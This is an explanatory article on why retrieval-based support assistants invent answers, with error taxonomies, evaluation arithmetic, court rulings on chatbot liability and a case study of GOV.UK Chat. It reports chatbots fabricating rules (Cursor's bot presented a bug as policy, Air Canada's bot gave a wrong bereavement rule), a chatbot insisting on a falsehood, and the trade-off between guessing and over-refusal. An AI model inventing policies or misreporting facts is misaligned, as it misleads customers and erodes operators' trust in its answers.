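# How task-specific AI assistants avoid invented answers and stay within their knowledge base

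## What a task-specific assistant is and how it goes wrong

A task-specific assistant is a conversational system that an organisation, called the operator, deploys and instructs for one job, such as answering customers' questions about their orders or explaining official guidance to the public. Some assistants work by text and others by voice, and most now run on a large language model, the kind of general text generator behind ChatGPT. Such a model can produce a fluent reply to almost any question, but an operator wants replies that come only from the assistant's knowledge base, meaning the approved documents or records for the job. When an assistant states a fact or rule that no approved source supports, the statement is a fabrication, which most papers call a hallucination.

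Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to tie a model to a knowledge base. Software searches the knowledge base for passages relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The model needs these passages because its own knowledge stops at the date of its training and, for most businesses, never included their internal rules. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the standard form as a fixed sequence that retrieves once and then generates. If that search returns the wrong passages, the system does not search again. Newer "agentic" designs let the model choose when to search, reword the query and search again. This repairs some failures but adds steps, and an early mistake can carry through to the answer.

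### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a shop's current rules give customers 30 days from delivery to return unused goods, give members of its loyalty scheme 60 days, and give everyone a year to return faulty goods. A customer asks, "Can I return this after 30 days?" A good reply would be "normally no", followed by the two exceptions. It would also be good to ask what the item is and whether it works, since the customer hasn't said.

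Before the customer types anything, the operator writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. These might tell the model to answer only from the passages supplied, to discuss only orders and returns, and to offer a human agent when the passages do not settle the matter. Models mostly follow such instructions, but a system prompt cannot guarantee that they will. The operator also loads the knowledge base and can introduce the first faults there. The terms of the loyalty scheme might be missing, or last year's returns page, with a 45-day limit, might still be there alongside the new one. The customer can then get a wrong answer even if every later step works perfectly.

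In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) catalogue failures in the later steps. They built a pipeline of the kind that companies use and sorted its failures into 16 classes, grouped by the stage that caused them. The classes leave out faults in the documents themselves, such as the missing loyalty terms and the stale returns page.

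Their first stage is chunking, in which software cuts each document into short passages, or chunks, because a search works better on a paragraph than on a whole manual. If the cut falls between the 30-day rule and the sentence "Members have 60 days", the second chunk doesn't mention returns, so a search for returns may miss it. Leung and colleagues call this context mismatch. In their example, a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons failed because the chunk with the answer referred only to "the country". Chunks can also be so small that a key phrase is cut off (overchunking) or so large that unrelated material dilutes the relevant line (underchunking).

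Retrieval comes next. An embedding model turns the question and every chunk into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the system picks the chunks nearest to the question. It may miss the right chunk (missed retrieval) or pick chunks that are only loosely related (low relevance). It may also match the question's words but not its intent (semantic drift). For example, a page about a 30-day free trial shares many words with our customer's question. Many systems then add a reranker, a second model that compares each candidate chunk with the question and passes on only the best few. A reranker can drop the chunk that mattered (low recall) or promote an irrelevant one (low precision). When the test pipeline was asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on, it answered New York. The documents didn't name an exchange, but highly ranked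 chunks mentioned New York.

With the chunks in hand, the model drafts an answer, and half of the 16 classes belong to this stage. Applied to the returns question, they look roughly like this:

- The model misreads the passage and counts the 30 days from the order date, when the rule counts from delivery (misinterpretation).
- It gives the basic rule and leaves out faulty goods (incomplete answer).
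- It explains how to post a parcel back, which is true and beside the point (contextual misalignment).
- It fills a gap from its training, where plenty of shops offer store credit after the deadline (parametric overreliance).
- It adds a detail with no basis anywhere, such as a £5 late-return fee (fabricated content).
- The passages do not cover the question and it answers regardless (abstention failure).
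- It gets the order of two dates wrong (chronological inconsistency), or the arithmetic (numerical error).

Abstention means declining to answer, asking for clarification or handing over to a person when the assistant lacks support for an answer. Failures to abstain can be subtle. Leung and colleagues' pipeline was asked how much a firm had raised in December 2018, and the text it retrieved covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising. The pipeline answered that the firm had raised nothing, although the text gave no evidence either way.

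Last, the draft may pass through a guardrail, a separate check that can block or change the user's message or the draft answer. A guardrail can miss a false statement or stop a correct one. Then the reply goes out, or the conversation moves to a human agent.

### Four kinds of bad outcome

The customer sees none of these stages, only the answer, which can fail in four ways that need different remedies. "You can return it for store credit up to 90 days" is a fabrication. "No, the limit is 30 days" is incomplete, which is as harmful as a fabrication for a customer with a broken kettle. "Yes, you have 45 days" is outdated, because it comes from an approved document that the shop should have removed. "I'm sorry, I can't help with returns" is a false refusal, because the assistant could and should have answered.

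Most technical checks measure groundedness, which means that the passages supplied to the model support every claim in the answer. Of the four replies, only the store-credit one is bound to fail that test. The 45-day answer is wrong but fully grounded, the bare 30-day answer is also grounded, and the refusal contains no claim to check.

The same cause can also lead to different outcomes. Leung and colleagues note that when retrieval misses the relevant chunk, the model may give part of an answer, invent the rest, or abstain even though an answer exists. An operator who counts only inventions will therefore overlook retrieval faults that lead to partial answers or abstentions.

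### Where the wrong answers came from

Leung and colleagues also put 3,108 English questions on finance, law and medicine through their pipeline and used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, to compare each reply with a reference answer. The judge marked 832 replies, about 27%, as wrong, and an automated procedure assigned each of these to a stage and a class. After they split the documents at sentence boundaries instead of at fixed lengths and passed more chunks to the model, wrong answers fell to 534.

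| Stage | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Largest class (before, after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 | Context mismatch (207, 78) |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 | Missed retrieval (229, 122) |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 | Low recall (53, 28) |
| Generation | 272 | 288 | Misinterpretation (178, 164) |
| All stages | 832 | 534 | |

About two thirds of the original errors arose before the model began writing its answer. Only 34 of the 832 were classified as fabricated content, and the authors conclude that hallucination gets more attention than its share of RAG errors deserves.

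That conclusion needs some care because the procedure assigns each error to a stage of the pipeline. The New York answer above therefore counts as a reranking error, although a reader would call it an invention. The number of replies containing an unsupported statement must be higher than 34, but the published counts do not show by how much. Fabricated content also rose from 34 to 53 after the changes. Part of that rise may be relabelling, since a wrong answer can only count against the drafting stage once the right passages have reached the model. The fall in total errors is better supported than the split between classes, because the labels are unreliable. The automated procedure agreed with human annotators on the responsible stage 57.8% of the time and on the error class 40.3% of the time.

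### Why models guess

Fabrication and failure to abstain both occur because a language model without the answer will often produce one anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best-known explanation. It argues that the problem begins in the first phase of training and persists in the second.

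In the first phase, pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that learns these patterns well will generate some falsehoods even if every sentence in the text is true. The clearest case is arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts errors on at least about a fifth of birthdays. A shop's returns window seems to be the same kind of fact, because nobody can work out from anything else about the shop whether the limit is 28, 30 or 45 days.

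The second phase, post-training, is supposed to teach the model to admit ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes its failure to do so to the benchmarks that developers tune models to do well on. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", as did nine of the ten popular ones the paper examined. Since guessing can raise a score and never lower it, models tuned on these benchmarks learn to guess. In a May 2025 test, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

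Their remedy is a penalty with a stated threshold. Choose a confidence level t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expression by (1 − t) simplifies it to p − t, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its formula), and 9 points at t = 0.9. Ordinary grading is the case t = 0, where there is no penalty and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

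An operator can use the formula in reverse to find how confident the assistant should be before it answers. If wrongly promising a refund does nine times as much harm as a correct reply does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues state that retrieval does not remove the problem, because under ordinary grading a guess still scores better than declining to answer when the search fails to produce a confident answer.

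They also reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, explains that a model can abstain. The paper's example is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which never hallucinates because it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. A general chatbot cannot be much like that program and stay useful, but a task-specific assistant can come much closer because its operator decides which questions it is there to answer. The paper does not measure how much guessing the grading causes, or include an experiment in which a model trained under the new rule guesses less.

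### How much current models guess

Leading models differ widely in this habit, according to a test by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the test as a measure of factual recall and hallucination. Each model is asked 3,000 open questions and has no tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The "hallucination rate" is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals.

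In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% applies only to the 42% of questions it did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to a little under 5% of all questions. A low rate does not mean a model knows a lot. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%, while GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on the share of questions answered correctly.

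More importantly, AA-Omniscience gives the models no documents, so its rates describe what a model does when it can't recall the answer. They don't estimate how often a support assistant makes up an answer when the right passage is in its input. The rates are plausibly relevant when a search finds nothing and only the system prompt discourages the model from guessing, but an operator would have to test that on its own system.

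### Measuring an assistant

Suppose an operator tests its assistant on 1,000 questions, trying an eager setting and a cautious one. 800 of the questions are in scope and have answers in the knowledge base. The other 200 are out of scope, either because the assistant isn't meant to answer them or because the knowledge base doesn't cover them. Any answer to an out-of-scope question counts as an error. All the figures in this example are invented.

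| | Eager | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, answered correctly | 700 | 470 |
| In scope, answered wrongly | 60 | 10 |
| In scope, declined | 40 | 320 |
| Out of scope, answered | 40 | 20 |
| Out of scope, declined | 160 | 180 |
| **Errors per answer** | 100 of 800 = 12.5% | 30 of 500 = 6% |
| **Errors per question** | 100 of 1,000 = 10% | 30 of 1,000 = 3% |
| **Answer rate** | 760 of 800 = 95% | 480 of 800 = 60% |
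| **False refusal rate** | 40 of 800 = 5% | 320 of 800 = 40% |

Errors per answer is the number of errors divided by the number of replies that attempt an answer. Errors per question is the number of errors divided by the total number of questions users asked. The answer rate is the share of in-scope questions that receive an answer, right or wrong. The false refusal rate is the share of in-scope questions that the assistant declines, so these two rates add up to 100%.

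A company could truthfully announce that the cautious setting halved errors per answer without mentioning that 230 fewer people got a correct reply. In the extreme case, an assistant that declines every question makes no errors.

Whether the cautious setting is better depends on how much harm an error does. Switching to it removes 70 errors but loses 230 correct answers, so it is worthwhile if one error does more harm than about 3.3 correct answers do good. In the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, that break-even point corresponds to a threshold t of roughly 0.77. The eager setting is probably better for opening hours, but perhaps not for rules on refunds or benefits.

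The mix of test questions also affects the error rate. If testers add another 1,000 questions about football and poetry and the assistant correctly declines them all, the eager setting's errors per question drop from 10% to 5%, although customers with real questions get no better service. Two published error rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator and come from similar questions.

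Reading thousands of replies to find the wrong answers is slow, so most evaluations use an LLM judge. The judge receives the question, the reply, written grading instructions and usually a reference answer or the source passages. LLM judges are good enough to be useful, but they make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues warn that these judges sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges from different developers for some of its tests, to reduce any bias towards answers from a judge's own model family.

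In a study by Leung and colleagues, human annotators reviewed 406 of the replies that the judge had marked wrong and confirmed that 377 of them (92.9%) were wrong, which suggests that the judge raised few false alarms. The annotators looked only at replies it had already flagged, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors it missed. Agreement between repeated runs can't replace human review. The judge classified each of the 832 errors ten times and chose the same class all ten times for 388 of them, yet its usual choice matched the human label in only about two cases in five.

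Small tests can also mislead, especially when the assistant makes no errors. If an assistant's true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit on p at the usual 95% confidence level. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A test of 150 questions with no errors is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, an assistant that answers 1,000 questions a day would give about 20 wrong answers daily. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no errors.

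That calculation assumes the questions are independent. Three hundred questions made by rewording 30 originals may provide little more information than the 30 did, and the limit for 30 is 10%. The questions also have to resemble what users ask. A judge that misses errors raises the limit further. If it overlooks half of all errors, n answers with no detected errors rule out only true error rates above about 6/n.

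## Air Canada, Cursor and New York City: assistants that invented rules

Air Canada, New York City and the company behind the coding tool Cursor have each run an assistant that gave people false information about the rules. The public evidence is a tribunal decision, company statements and reporters' tests. It shows what the wrong answers were but not how common they were. It also doesn't include a record of the steps the assistants took to produce those answers, so any account of which step failed is an inference.

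### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel". According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

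These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on written submissions.

Moffatt had bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November 2022, well within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the linked page. The representative said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

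Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own page contradicted it.
- The airline made the statement negligently. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
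- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
- The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. Rivers answered that it had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check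 one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but this defence failed because it never submitted them. It could not deduct a $200 goodwill coupon because there was no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it.

The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost with a base fare of $380 each way plus taxes and charges. Rivers put this at $650.88 in Canadian dollars, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The sum contains two slips of $10. The tickets cost $1,640.36 together, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outbound fare comes to $464.23, not $474.23. The damages should have been $670.88.)

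The decision doesn't establish that a language model hallucinated, although people often cite the case as an example of this. Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the Canadian law firm McMillan, points out that it may have been a rule-based system that matched keywords to prewritten replies, one of which was wrong or out of date. Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes this more likely. The case is therefore weak evidence about language models, though it clearly shows that an operator can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers.

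Which step failed depends on whether the chatbot's reply was scripted or written by a language model. If it was scripted, the fault was in the knowledge base. A groundedness check would have passed the reply, because the script was the approved source. To catch the error, staff would have had to compare each scripted answer with the policy page it linked to, and repeat the comparison whenever the policy changed. If a language model wrote the reply, either the model misinterpreted the policy or it wasn't given the policy. An automatic comparison with the linked page would probably have flagged that the reply extended the offer to people who had already travelled.

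### Cursor's login rule

There is no such doubt about Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the start-up Anysphere. In April 2025 some users were logged out when they switched between devices. Those who asked why received an email signed "Sam", the name of an AI support bot. The email said Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but no such rule existed. eWeek quotes the email from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

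A user posted about the logouts and the reply on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Many programmers work on more than one machine, and readers believed the rule was a real change of terms. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of users cancelling their subscriptions and complaints that the company had not been open about who was answering its email. How many users cancelled and how many people received the false reply are not public.

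Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, replied on Reddit that "we have no such policy" and blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes a report in The Register, the company refunded the user and began labeling AI-written support replies. It traced the logouts to a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

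Truell confirmed that the bot invented the rule but did not explain how. The bot most likely failed to abstain. The users' problem was a bug that the company was still investigating, so the help pages probably contained nothing about it and a better search would not have helped. The bot seems to have made up a rule similar to ones that many software companies have. A guardrail that required a supporting document for every statement of policy would have stopped the email, because no such document existed. The company could also have had the bot pass all reports of unexplained behaviour to a person.

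The labels that Anysphere added warn the reader, but they don't stop the bot from inventing rules. In this case, the invented rule presented a bug as intended behaviour, which gave customers a reason to stop reporting it.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023 the administration of Mayor Eric Adams released a chatbot to help business owners check city rules. It used Microsoft's cloud platform and was part of MyCity, a larger programme to bring the city's services together online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes a recording of a panel discussion in which Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case and added, "That can't happen to government."

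Reporters from the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY tested the bot in 2024 with questions about running a business and renting out property. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that some of its answers would have led businesses to break the law. According to the bot, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers (a federal housing subsidy), and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The bot also failed to give the correct minimum wage. Readers then tried their own questions, and it kept failing. The published results are not a random sample, so they do not give an error rate.

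Adams defended the project, promising to fix the problems and to have "the best chatbot system on the globe". The city improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the bot would answer. It also added a notice that users should not treat the replies as legal or professional advice, although the bot was meant to tell businesses what the rules were. By January 2026, users had to accept the bot's limitations before asking a question.

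That month the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and listed it, at around half a million dollars, among possible savings. A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' stories. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken the bot down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended". In the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, auditors put spending on the wider MyCity programme at $100 million and judged its management poor.

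The wrong answers suggest which step failed but don't prove it. In much of the United States a shop may refuse cash and a landlord may turn away a tenant with a housing voucher, but New York forbids both. The answers about cash and vouchers look like general American knowledge that the model picked up in training. If so, either retrieval did not find the local rule or the model did not use it. The answer about tips doesn't fit this explanation, because federal law also forbids employers to keep workers' tips.

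Whatever the cause, the city could have found these errors before launch. Its lawyers could have written a few dozen common questions with correct answers, and staff could have tested the bot on them before release and after every change. They would not have needed access to the model's inner workings, and the reporters did something similar from outside.

### Rulings on liability in 2025 and 2026

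Moffatt's case was small, and the airline presented little evidence. Courts have since gone into more detail. The ruling closest to an ordinary support assistant concerns Aesthetify, a German beauty clinic sued by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave the judgment in May 2026, and the association has published it.

In April 2025 someone asked the clinic's chatbot whether the two managing directors, doctors known in the German media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The bot said yes, although neither has any specialist qualification. In response to two further questions, it gave them two more titles, neither of which exists in Germany. According to the clinic, the bot drew only on material such as the clinic's own web pages and FAQs, and both sides agreed that these contained no false claim about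 the directors. The website had at some point advertised the genuine specialist titles of other doctors at the clinic. The model may have transferred those titles to the directors, but the court made no finding on this.

After the association sent a warning letter, the clinic switched the bot off and had it changed. A new prompt instruction required the bot to answer neutrally when a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter removed the word from replies. This worked, though the filter presumably also blocks true statements about doctors who hold such a title.

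The clinic argued that the bot worked autonomously and that nobody could have foreseen the answers. The judges held that the replies were the clinic's own commercial conduct, because it had chosen to use the bot and could control it, as the quick repair proved. They held that the clinic would be liable even if it had only owed reasonable precautions. It should have made the repair before launch, because prospective patients could be expected to ask about qualifications, standards in health care are strict and the repair was easy. The judges left open whether the same applies when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final in June 2026, with leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

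A court in Munich applied similar reasoning to Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, two publishers complained that these summaries associated them with subscription traps and other dubious practices. The summaries had mixed in information about unrelated companies, and the article shown as their leading source did not mention the publishers. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. They added that Google could compare a summary with the web pages behind it, which is in effect a groundedness check. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports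 that Google intends to appeal.

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a case about a general-purpose chatbot. The judgment is not public, but there are two detailed accounts: a court report in a provincial legal newspaper, 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), and a law firm's analysis, CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026).

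A user named Liang had asked the chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, it insisted that the campus was real and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's admissions information, it admitted the error and advised Liang to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

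The court held that the promise did not bind the company. Under Chinese law an AI system is not a person and cannot declare an intention, the company had not used it to convey one, and Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer. The court then considered whether the company was at fault for the false information. It said the company had a duty to screen strictly for illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy. It counted retrieval-augmented generation among those methods and found that the company had met all three requirements. Liang had also failed to prove any loss, or that the false answer had affected the decision about where to apply.

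A judge in the US state of Georgia also considered fault in a case about a general chatbot. The judge dismissed a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI in May 2025 after finding neither negligence nor actual malice, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

### Strict responsibility or reasonable precautions

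Under strict responsibility, an operator is responsible for its assistant's false statements even if the operator was careful. The best argument for this is that the operator chooses the assistant, benefits from it and holds the records, while the customer sees only the reply. Moffatt could not have shown how Air Canada had tested its chatbot, or even what kind of chatbot it was. A strict rule removes that burden of proof and gives operators a reason to take precautions that a court would not know to ask about. The Munich judges added that someone harmed by an invented statement may have nobody else to sue, since no human author or other website made it.

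DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian case and the one from Hamm may show a trend towards strict liability in practice. That may be right, but Rivers formally applied a test of reasonable care. Air Canada offered no evidence of care, so the decision doesn't show whether a company with a well-tested assistant would have been liable.

The argument for considering precautions starts from the fact that no operator of a general chatbot can eliminate errors. A senior judge of the Hangzhou court argues in the same newspaper that an ordinary product has a fixed function and known risks, whereas a chatbot composes a new response to whatever a user types. The judge says strict liability at this stage could deter innovation, while a fault rule lets courts raise the standard as technology improves. Strict liability might also push operators to decline many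 questions their assistants could have answered correctly, although none of these cases tests that.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The German courts ordered the defendants to stop making particular statements, which German law allows without proof of fault. Liang sought damages but could not show a loss. The courts do disagree about warnings. The Hangzhou court counted prominent notices in the company's favour, whereas the judges in Hamm rejected the clinic's claim that consumers know to check a chatbot's answers. They reasoned that many people trust a machine more than a person and that the clinic would hardly have installed the bot if it had expected customers to distrust it.

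Under AB 316, a 2025 California law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the claimant's share of the fault, according to DLA Piper.

For a task-specific assistant, the two standards may often produce the same result. The Hangzhou court was lenient partly because a general chatbot gets a huge number of unpredictable questions on every subject. An airline can predict that customers will ask about refunds, and it already knows the right answer. For roughly the same reason, the clinic in Hamm would have lost under either standard.

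The precautions test has its own weakness if courts accept the mere use of a standard method as proof of care. Retrieval is a standard method, but the pipeline that Leung and colleagues tested used it and still gave many wrong answers. An operator's measured error rate on its customers' questions would be much better evidence.

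## GOV.UK Chat: answers drawn from published guidance

The UK government has published accuracy figures for its assistant GOV.UK Chat and much of the detail of how it was engineered. Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, visas, driving and other topics from the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's main website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, quietly released Chat in the GOV.UK phone app on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that 7,800 people asked it 15,000 questions in those seven weeks. The government hopes Chat will reduce the load on its phone lines. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that some call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that officials think Chat could deal with up to half of those queries.

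An early prototype shows why the finished system has so many steps. In 2023 GDS tried a simple form of retrieval, in which software searched for whole GOV.UK pages and passed them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) reports that some questions went unanswered because the page was too long. The model also occasionally made things up, mostly when the question was ambiguous or inappropriate. GDS concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK.

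### Preparing the guidance

Chat searches only about 100,000 of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record that the technology department (DSIT) published in October 2025. (The figure in the launch announcements is 80,000.) A filter reads each page's metadata, meaning stored labels such as the document type, and drops whole documents that are likely to contain personal data or that don't suit a chatbot. The software also removes withdrawn pages and non-English pages, according to *Message Queue consumption*, a GDS page for developers. Removing withdrawn pages guards against outdated answers, like the 45-day returns limit in the shop example.

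The index must also match the current site. Whenever staff publish or change a page, the publishing system sends a message and Chat's software updates its copy. Messages can arrive in the wrong order, so the software first checks that it doesn't already hold a newer version. But if an update causes an error that the developers did not anticipate, the software discards the message and does not try again. Chat could presumably keep using the old text until someone fixes the fault.

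Filtering can leave Chat's answers incomplete, because they can't include an exception that appears only on an excluded page. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the knowledge base leaves out the manuals of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. These manuals explain tax rules in far more detail than the general guidance does.

Next, the software splits each page at its headings, which produces roughly 700,000 chunks, or about seven per page. Each chunk includes a description of its page and the headings above it, so the model receives a sentence such as "You must pay it back if your income is over £35,000" with a label showing what "it" is. This prevents context mismatch, the largest class of chunking error in the pipeline that Leung and colleagues tested. Splitting at headings also lets Chat link to the exact part of a page. In 2025, GDS considered moving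 to a Google search service but decided against it, partly because Google's automatic chunking would have lost those links (GDS, *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval*, 2025).

Finally, Amazon's embedding model Titan converts every chunk into numbers for the search.

### From question to answer

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides for the public, tested Chat with some common tax questions. In one, an imaginary pensioner with a £33,000 pension asked whether to "give you back my heating payment". The winter fuel payment helps older people with heating bills, and recipients with a taxable income above £35,000 must repay it. Only the answer is public, but the question would have gone through the following steps.

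GOV.UK Chat uses simple pattern matching to reject any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. A language model then checks for attempts to misuse the system. Users made 508 such attempts during Chat's two public pilots, and the Government Digital Service reports that the safeguards stopped them all.

Chat uses a language model as a router, which sorts each question by intent and picks a response from a fixed set of strategies. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the fullest account of the engineering, gives greetings, requests for advice and questions about guidance as examples of intents. Only questions about guidance need a search. Without a router, the system would look up passages for "Hi, how are you?" and ask the model to write an answer from them. Routing therefore keeps Chat from answering some questions it should decline, and lets it suggest a next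 step to people it can't help.

GDS gave Chat the ability to ask clarifying questions after the first pilot. In that pilot, some people worded their questions in ways that Chat couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer at all. "Heating payment" could refer to more than one benefit, including the Cold Weather Payment, so Chat can now ask which one the user means. Asking keeps Chat from wrongly refusing to answer, and it should also prevent some fabrications, since ambiguous questions caused many of the fabrications in the prototype.

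**Search.** Titan converts the question in the same way, and the software retrieves the chunks closest to it, a method called nearest-neighbour search. Because the search compares meanings, "heating payment" can find a page that only uses the term "Winter Fuel Payment", which a keyword search might miss. Unless the developers add a cut-off, the search returns passages even when no page answers the question, so a later step has to detect that they don't help.

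The government changed the rules on winter fuel payments in 2024 and again in 2025, and an old announcement can resemble the question more closely than the current guidance does. GDS staff therefore reviewed every document type on GOV.UK and gave each one a weight for re-ranking the results, which stops outdated or less authoritative pages from crowding out the right one. In an invented example, an announcement scores 0.82 for similarity and has a weight of 0.7, while a guidance page scores 0.78 and has a weight of 1. If the software multiplies score by weight, the guidance ranks higher, with 0.78 against 0.57. GDS has also experimented with adding keyword search and with a model that reads the question and each passage together, and it describes retrieval as unfinished work.

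**Drafting.** The chunks go to Anthropic's Claude in JSON, a text format with labelled fields, so the model can distinguish a heading from the text below it. The system prompt instructs Claude to use only GOV.UK guidance and ignore what it learned in training. This is meant to prevent the failure that probably affected New York's chatbot, which seemed to answer from general knowledge of American law. Claude can still fail to follow the instruction.

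Claude's output is also in JSON and includes a list of the sources it used. GDS says this approach makes the model cite its sources and avoid made-up links. Users can then check the answer, although a genuine link doesn't prove that the page supports the sentence above it.

**Partial answers.** When the guidance covers only part of a question, Chat answers that part and points to the most relevant page. A system limited to full answers would have to refuse or guess the rest. GDS wants Chat to acknowledge what these replies leave out.

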